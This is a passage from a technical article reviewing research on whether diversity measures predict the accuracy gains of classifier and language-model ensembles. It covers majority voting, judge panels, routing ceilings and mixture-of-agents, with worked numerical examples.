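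Brown and Kuncheva found it difficult to recommend a direct way to build the formula into a training algorithm. They mention DECORATE, an algorithm that makes members disagree with the ensemble wherever possible. In their formula, disagreement helps only where the vote is right, which suggests encouraging it only there.

Wood and colleagues measured the balance of the two terms, which they call the diversity-effect, for decision trees that classified handwritten digits by vote. Small random forests were less accurate than bagged trees, but larger forests were more accurate. As in the house-price experiment, greater diversity made up for the higher variance of the forest's trees.

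### Why no combiner removes the need for labels

Telling good diversity from bad requires knowing where the vote is right. Wood and colleagues prove that for the 0/1 loss, the difference between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss depends on the correct label, whatever combiner is used. For squared loss and cross-entropy, the right combiner makes this difference independent of the label.

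Their proof needs only one item. Suppose 60% of the members choose class 1 and 40% choose class 2. The members' average loss is 0.4 if class 1 is correct and 0.6 if class 2 is. The combiner has to output one of the two classes:

| Ensemble's answer | Gain if class 1 is correct | Gain if class 2 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.4 − 0 = +0.4 | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 |
| Class 2 | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 | 0.6 − 0 = +0.6 |

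The two gains differ in each row, so no formula that uses only the members' predictions can give the right value in both columns. If the combiner outputs a third class that no member chose, the gain still depends on which class is correct. It is −0.6 if class 1 is correct, −0.4 if class 2 is correct and +1 if the third class is correct.

This result still allows guarantees that assume something about the members' errors. Condorcet's theorem assumes that members err independently and are right more than half the time, but predictions alone cannot confirm either assumption. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) instead assumes a condition called competence, which rules out pathological votes.

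### What unlabeled disagreement can still show

Suppose three models answer 1,000 true-or-false questions. They are unanimous on 700 and split two to one on 300. The majority outvotes one model in three on 30% of the questions, so good and bad diversity add up to 0.1. Without any labels, this shows that the vote's accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the models' average accuracy. It doesn't show whether the vote is better or worse:

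| Splits in which the majority is right | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Gain over the average model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.10 | 0 | +10 points |
| 200 | 0.067 | 0.033 | +3.3 points |
| 150 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.067 | −3.3 points |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −10 points |

With three models and two possible answers, the vote beats the average model only if the majority is right in more than half of the cases where the models disagree. A measure of disagreement that ignores the true labels has the same value in all five rows. More disagreement increases how much accuracy the vote can gain or lose relative to the average model, but doesn't determine whether it gains or loses.

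Measuring the gain requires labels only for the 300 splits, or a random sample of them, because on a unanimous question the vote and every model give the same answer and the gain is zero. The labels on the other 700 questions still matter, because those questions include every one that all three models get wrong.

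## Tests of whether diversity measures predict ensemble gains

A diversity measure that cannot determine the gain in theory might still predict it well for the ensembles people actually build. Kuncheva and Whitaker checked this in four experiments with their ten measures. They used rank correlation, which compares two orderings and is 1 if they are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations were almost perfect in the most artificial experiment and mostly weak with real classifiers:

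| Ensembles | Members | Outcome | Rank correlation with the measures, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with equal accuracy and equal dependence | 3, 5 or 9 | Gain over the best member | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| All 563 ways for three members to get 18 of 30 items right | 3 | Vote accuracy | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| 14,700 ensembles on breast cancer data | 3 | Gain over the best member | 0 to 0.47 |
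| Bagged classifiers and random weak classifiers | 9 | Ensemble accuracy | 0.08 to 0.30 on average |

### From simulated records to real classifiers

For the simulation, Kuncheva and Whitaker generated correctness records without training any classifiers. All members of an ensemble had about the same accuracy on 1,000 items, either 60% or 70%, and every pair had roughly the same Q. They aimed for values of Q from −1 to 1, then discarded some ensembles so that the values they had reached were about equally common. Ensembles with lower Q had larger gains, and those with negative Q did better than independent ones. The worst ensembles had members that were positively dependent but not identical. Kuncheva and Whitaker warned that their design favored a high correlation between Q and the gain. If they had generated the records at random, most values of Q would have been close to zero and the pattern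 might not have appeared.

The next experiment used 563 ensembles whose members were again equally accurate, but the pairs within an ensemble could now differ in dependence. The correlation with vote accuracy fell to 0.51 for Q and 0.52 for eight of the other measures. Coincident failure diversity (CFD) correlated most strongly, at 0.74.

The third experiment used real classifiers. Kuncheva and Whitaker took ten measurements from images of breast tissue for each of 569 patients and divided the measurements among three members in every possible way, giving the members either four, four and two or four, three and three. They trained linear or quadratic classifiers on half the patients and tested them on the other half. (They count 14,700 ensembles, but this includes each set of three classifiers twice, in a different order. There are 7,350 distinct ensembles, and the duplicates don't affect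 the correlations.) With majority voting, no measure had a correlation above 0.38 with the gain over the best member. Across seven other ways of combining the outputs, the highest correlation was 0.47, between the measure of difficulty, θ, and the gain from averaging the members' probability estimates. However, ensembles that were less diverse by this measure had larger gains, the opposite of what one would hope for.

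The last experiment used ensembles of nine classifiers on two data sets, one of speech sounds and one of artificial points in a plane. Each ensemble consisted of bagged linear classifiers, bagged neural networks, or random linear classifiers that did better on the training data than always guessing the most common class. Each method produced 500 ensembles per data set. This time Kuncheva and Whitaker correlated the diversity measures with the ensemble's accuracy instead of its gain, and the average correlation was still no higher than 0.30. A few individual correlations were much stronger, such as −0.95 between the joint failure rate and the accuracy of the vote for bagged networks on the speech data. But among ensembles with similar average member accuracy, they saw no sign that a lower Q went with a more accurate vote.

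### Unequal dependence and the all-wrong rate

Kuncheva and Whitaker attributed the drop in the second experiment to unequal dependence between pairs. An average can conceal one pair that often fails together, as it does in the 30-item example. An item on which all three members fail also adds three shared failures but only one wrong vote, so

vote error = 3 × (mean joint failure rate) − 2 × (all-wrong rate).

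Every member of the 563 ensembles has an error rate of 40%, so the mean joint failure rate determines all the measures except Q and CFD. The measures it determines therefore don't reflect any difference in vote accuracy that comes from the rate at which all members are wrong.

Unequal dependence cannot be the whole explanation, though. All the pairs in ensembles A, B and C from the first section have the same two-by-two table, yet the ensembles' votes are right on 40%, 60% and 80% of items. The correlations in the simulation could be so high only if the program that generated the records also produced similar all-wrong rates for three-member ensembles with the same Q. Ensembles of real classifiers with the same Q may not have similar all-wrong rates.

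### Unequal accuracy, a narrow range and small gains

With real classifiers, the members' accuracies also differ. Here are two ensembles whose members fail independently:

| Members' accuracies | Average accuracy | Vote accuracy | Gain over the average member | Gain over the best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 70% | 78.4% | +8.4 points | +8.4 points |
| 90%, 60%, 60% | 70% | 79.2% | +9.2 points | −10.8 points |

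Q and the error correlation are zero for every pair of classifiers in both ensembles, so neither can predict which ensemble's vote will beat its best member. Mean disagreement is slightly higher in the second ensemble, at 0.44 against 0.42, so using it would predict the wrong ensemble. On the breast cancer data, individual classifiers' accuracy ranged from 68% to 94%.

The ensembles also differed less in diversity than the simulated ones. Shipp and Kuncheva (2002), in *Relationships between combination methods and measures of diversity in combining classifiers*, used the same design on the breast cancer data and found that average Q ranged from 0.30 to 0.99, about a third of the full range from −1 to 1. None of the ensembles had negative dependence.

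A narrow range lowers a correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Suppose gain rises in a straight line with diversity, apart from some unrelated variation, and the ordinary correlation between them is 0.95. If the unrelated variation stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.71 when the spread of diversity shrinks to a third, and to 0.29 when it shrinks to a tenth.

Kuncheva and Whitaker suggested that diversity measures may be unable to detect small improvements in accuracy, which they considered typical of practical problems. In the breast cancer experiment, the vote's accuracy was within a few percentage points of the best member's, and one percentage point was about three patients in the test half. Kuncheva and Whitaker left open whether AdaBoost, which produces members that differ more, would show a clearer relationship between diversity and improvement.

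### Measures that include the members' error rate

Shipp and Kuncheva compared ten diversity measures with the accuracy of ten combination methods. Besides the breast cancer ensembles, they built 560 ensembles on data from 768 people tested for diabetes. Only the joint failure rate and θ had correlations with majority-vote accuracy above 0.3 in absolute value on both data sets. The correlations for the joint failure rate were −0.42 on the breast cancer data and −0.57 on the diabetes data, and those for θ were −0.60 and −0.42. The correlation for CFD was 0.65 on the diabetes data but only 0.24 on the breast cancer data.

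Shipp and Kuncheva suspected that the joint failure rate and θ did better because "they are not exactly measures of diversity". The formulas for three members support this suspicion. With average error rate p̄ and mean disagreement D̄,

mean joint failure rate = p̄ − D̄/2 and θ = p̄(1 − p̄) − D̄/3.

Both contain the members' error rate, which also affects the vote's accuracy, so their correlation with that accuracy is partly circular. To see this without any effect of dependence, compare two ensembles of three independent members:

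| | Members with 10% error rates | Members with 20% error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean joint failure rate | 1% | 4% |
| θ | 0.030 | 0.053 |
| Vote accuracy | 97.2% | 89.6% |
| Gain | 7.2 points | 9.6 points |

Lower values of both measures go with a more accurate vote, but also with a smaller gain, because accurate members leave less room for improvement. The same reversal appears in the breast cancer results. Shipp and Kuncheva calculated ordinary correlations with accuracy, and Kuncheva and Whitaker calculated rank correlations with gain, so the sizes are not strictly comparable, but the signs are:

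| Measure | Correlation with the vote's accuracy | Correlation with the vote's gain over the best member |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate | −0.42 | +0.18 |
| θ | −0.60 | +0.35 |
| Mean disagreement | +0.02 | +0.33 |
| CFD | +0.24 | +0.38 |

Picking the ensembles with the lowest θ would tend to give accurate votes but below-average gains. Shipp and Kuncheva concluded that it makes more sense to calculate the ensemble's accuracy directly. That calculation needs no labels beyond those used to compute either measure.

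### Diversity and voting margins

Tang and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation based on margins. An ensemble's margin on an item is the share of members that are right minus the share that are wrong. If k of L members fail, the margin is 1 − 2k/L, and the vote is right when the margin is positive. Schapire and colleagues introduced margins to ensemble research in 1998 to explain the success of boosting, the family of methods that includes AdaBoost. They proved an upper limit on the error rate for new data that falls as margins on the training data grow. Later work tied this limit to the smallest margin on any training item.

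The average margin is 1 − 2p̄, and the smallest margin cannot exceed the average. The two are equal only if the same number of members fail on every item. The six measures that Tang and colleagues studied also indicate the greatest diversity under this condition. For a given average accuracy, maximizing diversity would therefore also maximize the smallest margin.

In practice this maximum is usually out of reach, and below it more diversity can come with a smaller minimum margin. The six measures depend on the average of k², while the smallest margin depends only on the largest k. Here are two ensembles of five members tested on ten items:

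| | Ensemble S | Ensemble T |
|---|---|---|
| Items with no failures | 2 | 5 |
| Items with one failure | 7 | 0 |
| Items with two failures | 0 | 5 |
| Items with three failures | 1 | 0 |
| Average member accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Mean disagreement | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Smallest margin | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Vote accuracy | 90% | 100% |

S is more diverse by all six measures, but T has the larger minimum margin and the more accurate vote. Tang and colleagues generated 10,000 random sets of correctness records with an average accuracy of 70% and found that diversity and the minimum margin tended to rise together, but only weakly.

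This explains why greater diversity may fail to improve the guarantee, but a better guarantee may not bring better accuracy. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble with the largest possible minimum margin may overfit noisy data. Bian and Chen (2019), in *When does Diversity Help Generalization in Classification Ensembles?*, also used margins to connect diversity with accuracy on new data. They defined their own diversity measure and found that raising it reduced error effectively only within certain ranges.

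### Choosing members by their diversity

Tang and colleagues tested whether diversity measures, even if they are only weak predictors, can help in choosing which ensemble members to keep. On 11 two-class data sets, they trained 300 support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, and started each ensemble with the one that had the lowest training error. They then added 149 more, each time choosing the classifier that most increased diversity on the training data. On nine of the data sets, none of the six measures produced an ensemble that beat the better of two single classifiers.

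The measures that ignore accuracy could do particularly badly. On a heart disease data set, choosing members by disagreement gave an error rate of 26.2%, compared with 16.5% when choosing by joint failure rate and 16.4% for a single classifier of the same type. A classifier can disagree with the others by being wrong more often, and the disagreement measure does not penalize this. The experiment did not include ensembles chosen at random or for their accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from using diversity.

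In *Diversity in Classifier Ensembles: Fertile Concept or Dead End?* (2013), Didaci, Fumera and Roli cite earlier studies in which selecting members by diversity gave no significant advantage over selecting them for the accuracy of the resulting ensemble. In one of those studies, selecting by diversity did significantly worse. They also point out that bagging, random forests and AdaBoost work well without calculating any diversity measure.

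Didaci and colleagues extended the decomposition into good and bad diversity to any number of classes and any combination method, hoping that an exact formula might do better than the existing measures. But calculating the formula's diversity term requires the ensemble's answer and the correct label for each item, which already give the ensemble's accuracy. They concluded that the practical usefulness of even exact measures "remains questionable".

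Later experiments by some of the same researchers found a more limited use for diversity measures. In *An empirical investigation on the use of diversity*, Ahmed, Didaci and colleagues selected members from bagged ensembles and found further evidence against relying on these measures, but combining diversity with the ensemble's measured accuracy could help when there was little labeled data for the selection. A follow-up on 37 data sets, *Using diversity for classifier ensemble pruning* (2017), reported that this combination can be better than accuracy alone. The combination probably helps because some candidates look accurate by luck when there are few labels, and a second criterion makes the choice depend less on that luck.

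### A model that predicts the vote's accuracy

The strongest result in favor of diversity measures comes from Lim and Durrant (2020), in *A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*. In contrast to the earlier work, they report that the error correlation can predict a vote's accuracy "ridiculously well". They put the average error correlation r into a probability model, together with the number of members and the members' average accuracy p, instead of looking for a direct relationship between diversity and accuracy.

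The model is an urn in which a share p of the balls is black and the rest are white. Each member draws a ball in turn and is right if the ball is black. The ball then goes back with extra balls of the same color, so each right answer makes the next member more likely to be right. If the number of extra balls is r/(1 − r) times the original number in the urn, the errors of any two members have correlation r. The model also allows fractions of a ball and, within limits, negative correlations. When r is zero, it gives the binomial formula for independent voters.

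The urn supplies the all-wrong rate, which pairwise measures leave open. In ensembles A, B and C, each member is 60% accurate and each pair has an error correlation of 1/6. This corresponds to three black balls and two white ones, with one ball added after each draw. The chance that all three members draw white is

2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 = 11.4%.

The joint failure rate is 20%, so the vote error is 3 × 20% − 2 × 11.4% = 37.1%, and the predicted vote accuracy is 62.9%. This prediction is the same for all three ensembles. It is close to the actual accuracy of B (60%) but far from that of A (40%) and C (80%). The model is therefore useful only if real ensembles behave like draws from the urn.

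The model's predictions were mostly accurate for the ensembles that Lim and Durrant built. They trained up to 250 members of the same type on random selections of features, random projections of the data or random samples of it. Some tasks were synthetic, and others used real data, such as telling handwritten 7s from 9s or positive film reviews from negative ones. They estimated p and r on held-out labeled data and compared the predictions with the vote's average accuracy over 30 or 100 repetitions. The predictions were off by less than 2 percentage points on the synthetic tasks and by at most 4.6 points on the real ones, and most errors were much smaller. The model could fail when each member had access to very few features.

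Predictions were generally less accurate when they assumed independence or used another measure in place of r. Yule's Q made the members appear too similar, but this is not a fair test of Q as a measure of dependence. The urn requires a correlation, and Q is on a different scale. For the pairs in ensembles A, B and C, Q is 0.33 and the error correlation is 0.17.

These results do not contradict those of Kuncheva and Whitaker, who asked whether a measure could predict the gain on its own. It could not do so even if the urn model were exactly right. Here are the model's predictions for three equally accurate members with an error correlation of 1/6:

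| Members' accuracy | Vote accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 60% | 62.9% | 2.9 points |
| 70% | 75.0% | 5.0 points |
| 90% | 94.3% | 4.3 points |

The error correlation is the same in every row, so it cannot explain why the gains differ. Lim and Durrant's model takes accuracy into account, and their method of building ensembles keeps other differences small. All members of an ensemble come from one procedure, and on the synthetic tasks their accuracies had a standard deviation of only about 1.2 percentage points. Averaging over many repetitions also removes much of the luck that affects a single ensemble. These conditions resemble those of Kuncheva and Whitaker's simulation, in which the measures also did well. Wood and colleagues similarly concluded from their exact decompositions that one should not expect a strong correlation between diversity and gain when anything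 other than the number of members varies.

Kuncheva and Whitaker's bagged ensembles also came from a single procedure, but among those with similar average accuracy, a lower Q did not go with a more accurate vote. This remains unexplained. Lim and Durrant predicted averages over repeated runs rather than results for individual ensembles like these, which had nine classifiers each, so their results don't show whether the model could be used to pick the best of several such ensembles.

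Under the model, if two large ensembles have the same average accuracy, above 50%, the one with the lower r + (1 − r)/N should usually vote more accurately, where N is the number of members. So 10 members with a correlation of 0.1 (a value of 0.19) should do slightly better than 1,000 members with a correlation of 0.2 (a value of 0.201). An engineer could estimate r from a few members and use this rule to decide whether to train hundreds more.

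### Retests since 2020

Recent studies have found the same difficulties with newer models. *A Diversity-optimized Deep Ensemble Approach for Accurate Plant Leaf Disease Detection* (2025) ranked ensembles of image classifiers by several measures. Some ensembles were more than 99.5% accurate, but none of these ranked in the top ten by Cohen's kappa, disagreement or the Kohavi-Wolpert variance. Generalized diversity did better. The best single model was already 99.15% accurate, so the possible gains were even smaller than in the breast cancer experiment.

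*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) is a more thorough retest that used language models and adjusted for their accuracy. It examined every possible group of three from 30 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning; 22 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions; and 20 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. A group's vote counted as right if at least two of its three models were right.

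| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups whose vote beat their best member | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
| Average gain over the best member | −3.7 points | −2.7 points | −7.1 points |
| Rank correlation of disagreement with gain | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.59 |
| The same, adjusted for best and average accuracy | +0.29 | +0.25 | −0.13 |
| Rank correlation of joint failure rate with gain | −0.48 | −0.30 | −0.18 |
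| The same, adjusted for best and average accuracy | −0.40 | −0.52 | −0.18 |
| The same, adjusted for all three accuracies | −0.28 | −0.20 | −0.07 |

Before any adjustment, more disagreement correlated with worse results on all three tests. Weak models disagree more with the others and pull the vote's accuracy below the best member's, so disagreement largely indicated low accuracy. After Kim adjusted for the best and average accuracy, more disagreement correlated with better results on the two multiple-choice tests.

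The joint failure rate kept its negative sign, but this is partly a matter of arithmetic. Subtracting the vote error, as given earlier for three members, from the best member's error shows that

gain over the best member = 1 − best accuracy − 3 × (mean joint failure rate) + 2 × (all-wrong rate).

Kim therefore treats the size of the correlation, not its sign, as the main finding. The correlation shrank when the adjustment included all three models' accuracies, and on MuSiQue the result was compatible with no relationship. In an exploratory analysis, Kim tried to predict gains on questions left out of the calculation. None of the study's five diversity measures materially improved predictions that already used all three accuracies.

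## Diversity and gains in neural-network and language-model ensembles

Kim's finding that disagreement mostly indicates weak members has a precedent in work on neural networks. A common way to build an ensemble of networks is to train several copies of one design from different random starting weights and average their probability estimates. Because the copies share a design and training data, one idea is to train them to disagree more. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on 574 ensembles of image classifiers.

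They trained the members of each ensemble together and added a reward for diversity to the usual training goal, using four different measures of diversity. They also tried the opposite, a penalty for diversity. The results depended on the size of the networks:

| Training | Networks | Ensembles | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity rewarded | Small | 86 | Better in 73% |
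| Diversity rewarded | Large | 134 | Worse in 61%, no significant change in 29% |
| Diversity penalized | Small | 82 | Worse in 56%, no change in 40%, better in 4% |
| Diversity penalized | Large | 149 | Similar or better in 74% |

Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how often a network is both right and confident. Suppose four networks each give the correct class a probability of 99%. They can hardly become more diverse unless at least one becomes less accurate. If one drops to 60%, the members' average cross-entropy rises from 0.010 to 0.135. Averaging their probabilities lowers the loss by only 0.021, so the ensemble's loss still rises from 0.010 to 0.114. Large networks make many confident, correct predictions, and a reward for diversity acts on these as well as on the mistakes. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the images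 on which the reward had increased diversity the most. Large networks that predict numbers could still benefit from the reward, because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

Mixing network designs can also add diversity, without necessarily making any member worse. In over 1,000 further ensembles of four networks, those that mixed designs did slightly better than those that used a single design when the members' average loss was the same. But the strongest networks formed the best ensembles, even though their predictions were nearly identical.

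### Disagreement relative to error

Another paper from 2023, *When are ensembles really effective?*, compares the members' disagreement with their error rate. It defines two ratios:

disagreement-error ratio = average disagreement / average error rate

ensemble improvement rate = (average error rate − vote's error rate) / average error rate.

Disagreement here is the probability that two members drawn at random, possibly the same one twice, choose different labels. An improvement rate of 0.5 means the vote makes half as many errors as the average member.

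The improvement rate cannot exceed the disagreement-error ratio. For two classes, this follows from the formula for good and bad diversity. If a share w of the members is wrong on an item, the outvoted share is the smaller of w and 1 − w. Two random members disagree with probability 2w(1 − w), which is at least as large as the outvoted share because the larger of w and 1 − w is at least one half. Good and bad diversity add up to the average outvoted share, so their sum cannot exceed the disagreement rate. The gain over the average member is good diversity minus bad diversity, so it cannot exceed the disagreement rate either. For example, if the members err on 20% of items and disagree on 10%, the vote can remove at most half of the errors.

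A guarantee that the vote will help needs the condition called competence. For every t between 0 and 1/2, items on which the share of wrong members is at least t but below 1/2 must be at least as common as items on which it is between 1/2 and 1 − t. Roughly, narrow wins must be at least as common as equally narrow losses. Ensemble A from the first section fails this test, because it loses 60% of items by one vote and wins none by one vote. If an ensemble is competent, its vote is at least as accurate as its average member, and for K classes

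improvement rate ≥ (2(K − 1)/K) × disagreement-error ratio − (3K − 4)/K.

For two classes, the right-hand side is the ratio minus 1. For ten classes, it is 1.8 times the ratio, minus 2.6, so the bound guarantees an improvement only when the ratio exceeds about 1.44.

Competence held in all the paper's tests on held-out data. As member size varied, the two ratios rose and fell together, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six of eight settings and about 0.8 in the other two. The ratios were often below 1 for large networks that fit their training data perfectly, and they were below 1 for ensembles of BERT, an early language model, on all seven language tasks tested. The ratios for random forests didn't fall in this way as their trees grew.

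These correlations are much higher than most of those in the previous section, but each setting used one training procedure and one data set. The improvement rate also measures the gain over the average member, while someone who can choose the best member will care more about the gain over the best member.

### The effective number of votes

Researchers often use a panel of language models to grade other models' answers by majority vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much such a panel gains from its size. For 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset, nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

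The effective number of votes comes from the variance of the panel's average. Suppose k judges have correctness records with the same variance v, and every pair has error correlation φ. By the same sum of variances and covariances as in Ueda and Nakano's formula, the share of judges that are right has variance

v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k.

For n independent judges, the variance would be v/n. The two are equal when

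n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

This is the inverse of Tumer and Ghosh's factor, (1 + δ(L − 1))/L, except that their δ is the correlation between the noise in probability estimates and φ is the correlation between failures. Lim and Durrant's model suggests comparing large ensembles by r + (1 − r)/N, which is also 1 divided by the effective number of votes.

The average error correlation between Kohli's judges was 0.391, so nine judges amount to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would barely help:

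| Judges | Effective votes if φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

As more judges are added, the number of independent votes they are equivalent to approaches a limit of 1/φ, where φ is the correlation between judges. Halving the correlation to 0.2 would make nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, which is more than any number of judges could reach at the original correlation.

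Kohli repeated the test on a second collection of sentence pairs (SNLI), on a task of choosing the likelier of two explanations (AlphaNLI) and on a task of choosing the better of two chatbot answers (RewardBench). A simulation estimated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges had voted independently, each with its own pattern of errors:

| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Panel if independent |
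|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat the best judge on MNLI by 0.2 points, or two items out of 1,000, and did worse than the best judge on the other three tasks. But the average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, so the panel was 4.5 points better, on average, than a judge picked at random.

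Choosing judges from different families did not make their errors independent. The three most correlated pairs on MNLI all came from different families, and a panel with only the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the full panel's effective votes from 2.18 to 1.94. Weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by only 0.2 points, while removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points. The panel also included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have surpassed, so these results may not hold for current judges.

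Like other pairwise statistics, the effective number of votes doesn't determine how accurate the majority vote is. Ensembles A, B and C from the first section all have 3/(1 + 2 × 1/6) = 2.25 effective votes, but their majority votes are correct on 40%, 60% and 80% of items.

### The ceiling set by the all-wrong rate

Instead of voting, a system can use a router, a program that decides which model should answer each question. Chen points out that routers and votes share a simple limit. If the final answer is always one of the members' answers, it must be wrong whenever all of them are wrong, so

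accuracy ≤ 1 − all-wrong rate.

A perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever there is one, reaches this ceiling. The largest possible gain over the best member is therefore the best member's error rate minus the all-wrong rate. Chen measured both rates on three kinds of task:

| | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Competitive programming | Multiple-choice science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
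| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Items | 330 | 63 | 130 |
| Best model | 83.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| All-wrong rate | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Ceiling | 94.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Largest possible gain | 11.2 points | 9.6 points | 15.4 points |

The limit does not apply to a method that can produce an answer none of the models gave. If the true value is 10, the average of 8 and 12 is right although both estimates are wrong, and a language model that reads several wrong solutions could write a correct one. The subtitle of Chen's paper mentions mixture-of-agents, in which a model writes the final answer after reading the others' answers, but the proof covers this method only when the final answer matches one of theirs.

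All 67 models failed on 17 of the 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Pairwise measures do not determine this all-wrong rate, but they yield a prediction under a standard assumption. Chen gave each model a hidden score on every problem and counted a failure whenever the score fell below a threshold. The scores were assumed to follow a joint normal distribution, with correlations fitted to how often each pair of models failed together. This predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. A simpler version with one correlation for all pairs predicted 2.1%. Both predictions fall below the 95% confidence interval for the true rate, which is wide (3.0% to 8.1%) because there were only 17 such problems.

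Calculations with hidden scores must use the correlation between those scores, which averaged 0.78 on these problems, rather than the correlation between correctness records, which averaged 0.53. Using 0.53 in the simpler version would predict an all-wrong rate of only 0.16%. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis, which made the observed rate look 32 times as high as predicted.

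One explanation for the remaining gap is that some problems are too hard for every model. Suppose every model fails on the same 5% of problems, and each fails independently on 10% of the rest. Each model then has an error rate of 14.5%, and each pair has an error correlation of 0.31. The all-wrong rate stays above 5% no matter how many models are in the pool. Under the joint normal distribution it would fall toward zero, so the prediction would get worse as the pool grew. Chen saw this pattern in random subsets of the 67 models. The simpler version was accurate for pairs, but for the full pool the observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction.

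The format of the questions also affects the ceiling. Chen asked 79 of the science questions again without the answer options and used a panel of five language models to grade the answers. All the models failed on the same ten questions (12.7%), although at least one model had answered each of them correctly in multiple-choice form. This is partly because models can guess the right option in a multiple-choice test. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in a million. Some of the 15.4 points of possible gain in the table therefore probably come from questions that models answered correctly only by guessing, and a router can't predict which model will guess correctly.

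### Why votes fall short of the ceiling

In the Colombian law benchmark of October 2026, 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% |
| Majority vote | 84.3% |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

The majority vote of the 15 models scored almost 10 points higher than the average model but lower than the best one. The two possible causes of that loss, shared errors and weak members, both seem to matter. If the models had erred independently at the rates reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time, which suggests that shared errors lowered the score. Weak members seem to have lowered it too, because 15 copies of the best model would share every error and still score 90.5%, more than the actual vote did.

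A vote could not come close to the 98.4% ceiling. On 27 of the questions, three or fewer models were right. On each of these, at least 12 models chose among the three wrong options, so one of those options received at least four votes and beat the correct answer. A vote could therefore be right on at most 278 questions (91.1%), only two more than the best model.

Faults in the test also raise the all-wrong rate. All 15 models missed the same five questions. One depended on a document the models had not been given, and the paper classifies another as ambiguous and a third as a matter of contested legal doctrine. More capable models might not do better on questions like these.

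With three models, the vote does better than the best member only on items where that member is wrong and both others are right, and worse only where the best member is right and both others are wrong. The ceiling is higher than the best member's accuracy if at least one other member is right on any item the best member gets wrong. Kim found at least one such item for every group of three on all three tests. But on average, the other two members outvoted a correct best member 2.7 to 3.9 times as often as they corrected a wrong one.

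Comparing the vote with the best member is somewhat unfair to the vote, because one has to know which member is best. When Kim chose the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the share of groups whose vote beat that member rose from 10% to 16% on MMLU-Pro, from 5% to 13% on TruthfulQA and from 0.6% to 3.4% on MuSiQue. The vote still lost or tied in most groups.

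Routers have not done much better than votes. Chen trained three routers on a mix of mostly easy questions, where the best of 15 models was right 92.3% of the time and the ceiling for routing was 96.7%. The best of these routers captured an estimated 9% of the possible gain, which was not distinguishable from zero. A fourth router, the language model GPT-5-mini, read each question and a summary of every model's strengths, and it sent every question to the model that was best overall.

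### Sampling one model or mixing several

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so several answers from one model can also form an ensemble. Comparing such an ensemble with one that mixes different models is a stricter test of whether mixing is worthwhile, because both can use the same number of answers.

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes a strong case for mixing models. In its method, several models answer a question, and models in the next layer read those answers before writing their own. Using only open models, the method scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. On this benchmark, a GPT-4-based grader compares answers with reference answers.

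Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, then replaced the mixture with six answers from its strongest model and kept the same model to write the final answer:

| Source of answers | AlpacaEval 2.0 score |
|---|---|
| Average of the six models, one answer each | 37.3 |
| Strongest model, one answer | 53.1 |
| Six models combined | 59.1 |
| Six answers from the strongest model combined | 65.7 |

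Mixing models beat a single answer from the strongest model, but using repeated answers from that model gave twice the improvement. The other five models scored between 25.4 and 43.9, so including them lowered the quality of the answers the final model read.

In further experiments with three smaller models, Li and colleagues varied which models contributed and how random their answers were. When the contributing models' average accuracy stayed the same, more diverse answers went with better results. But a typical difference in average accuracy mattered 1.4 times as much as a typical difference in diversity on general knowledge, 1.7 times as much on mathematics and 3.2 times as much on code.

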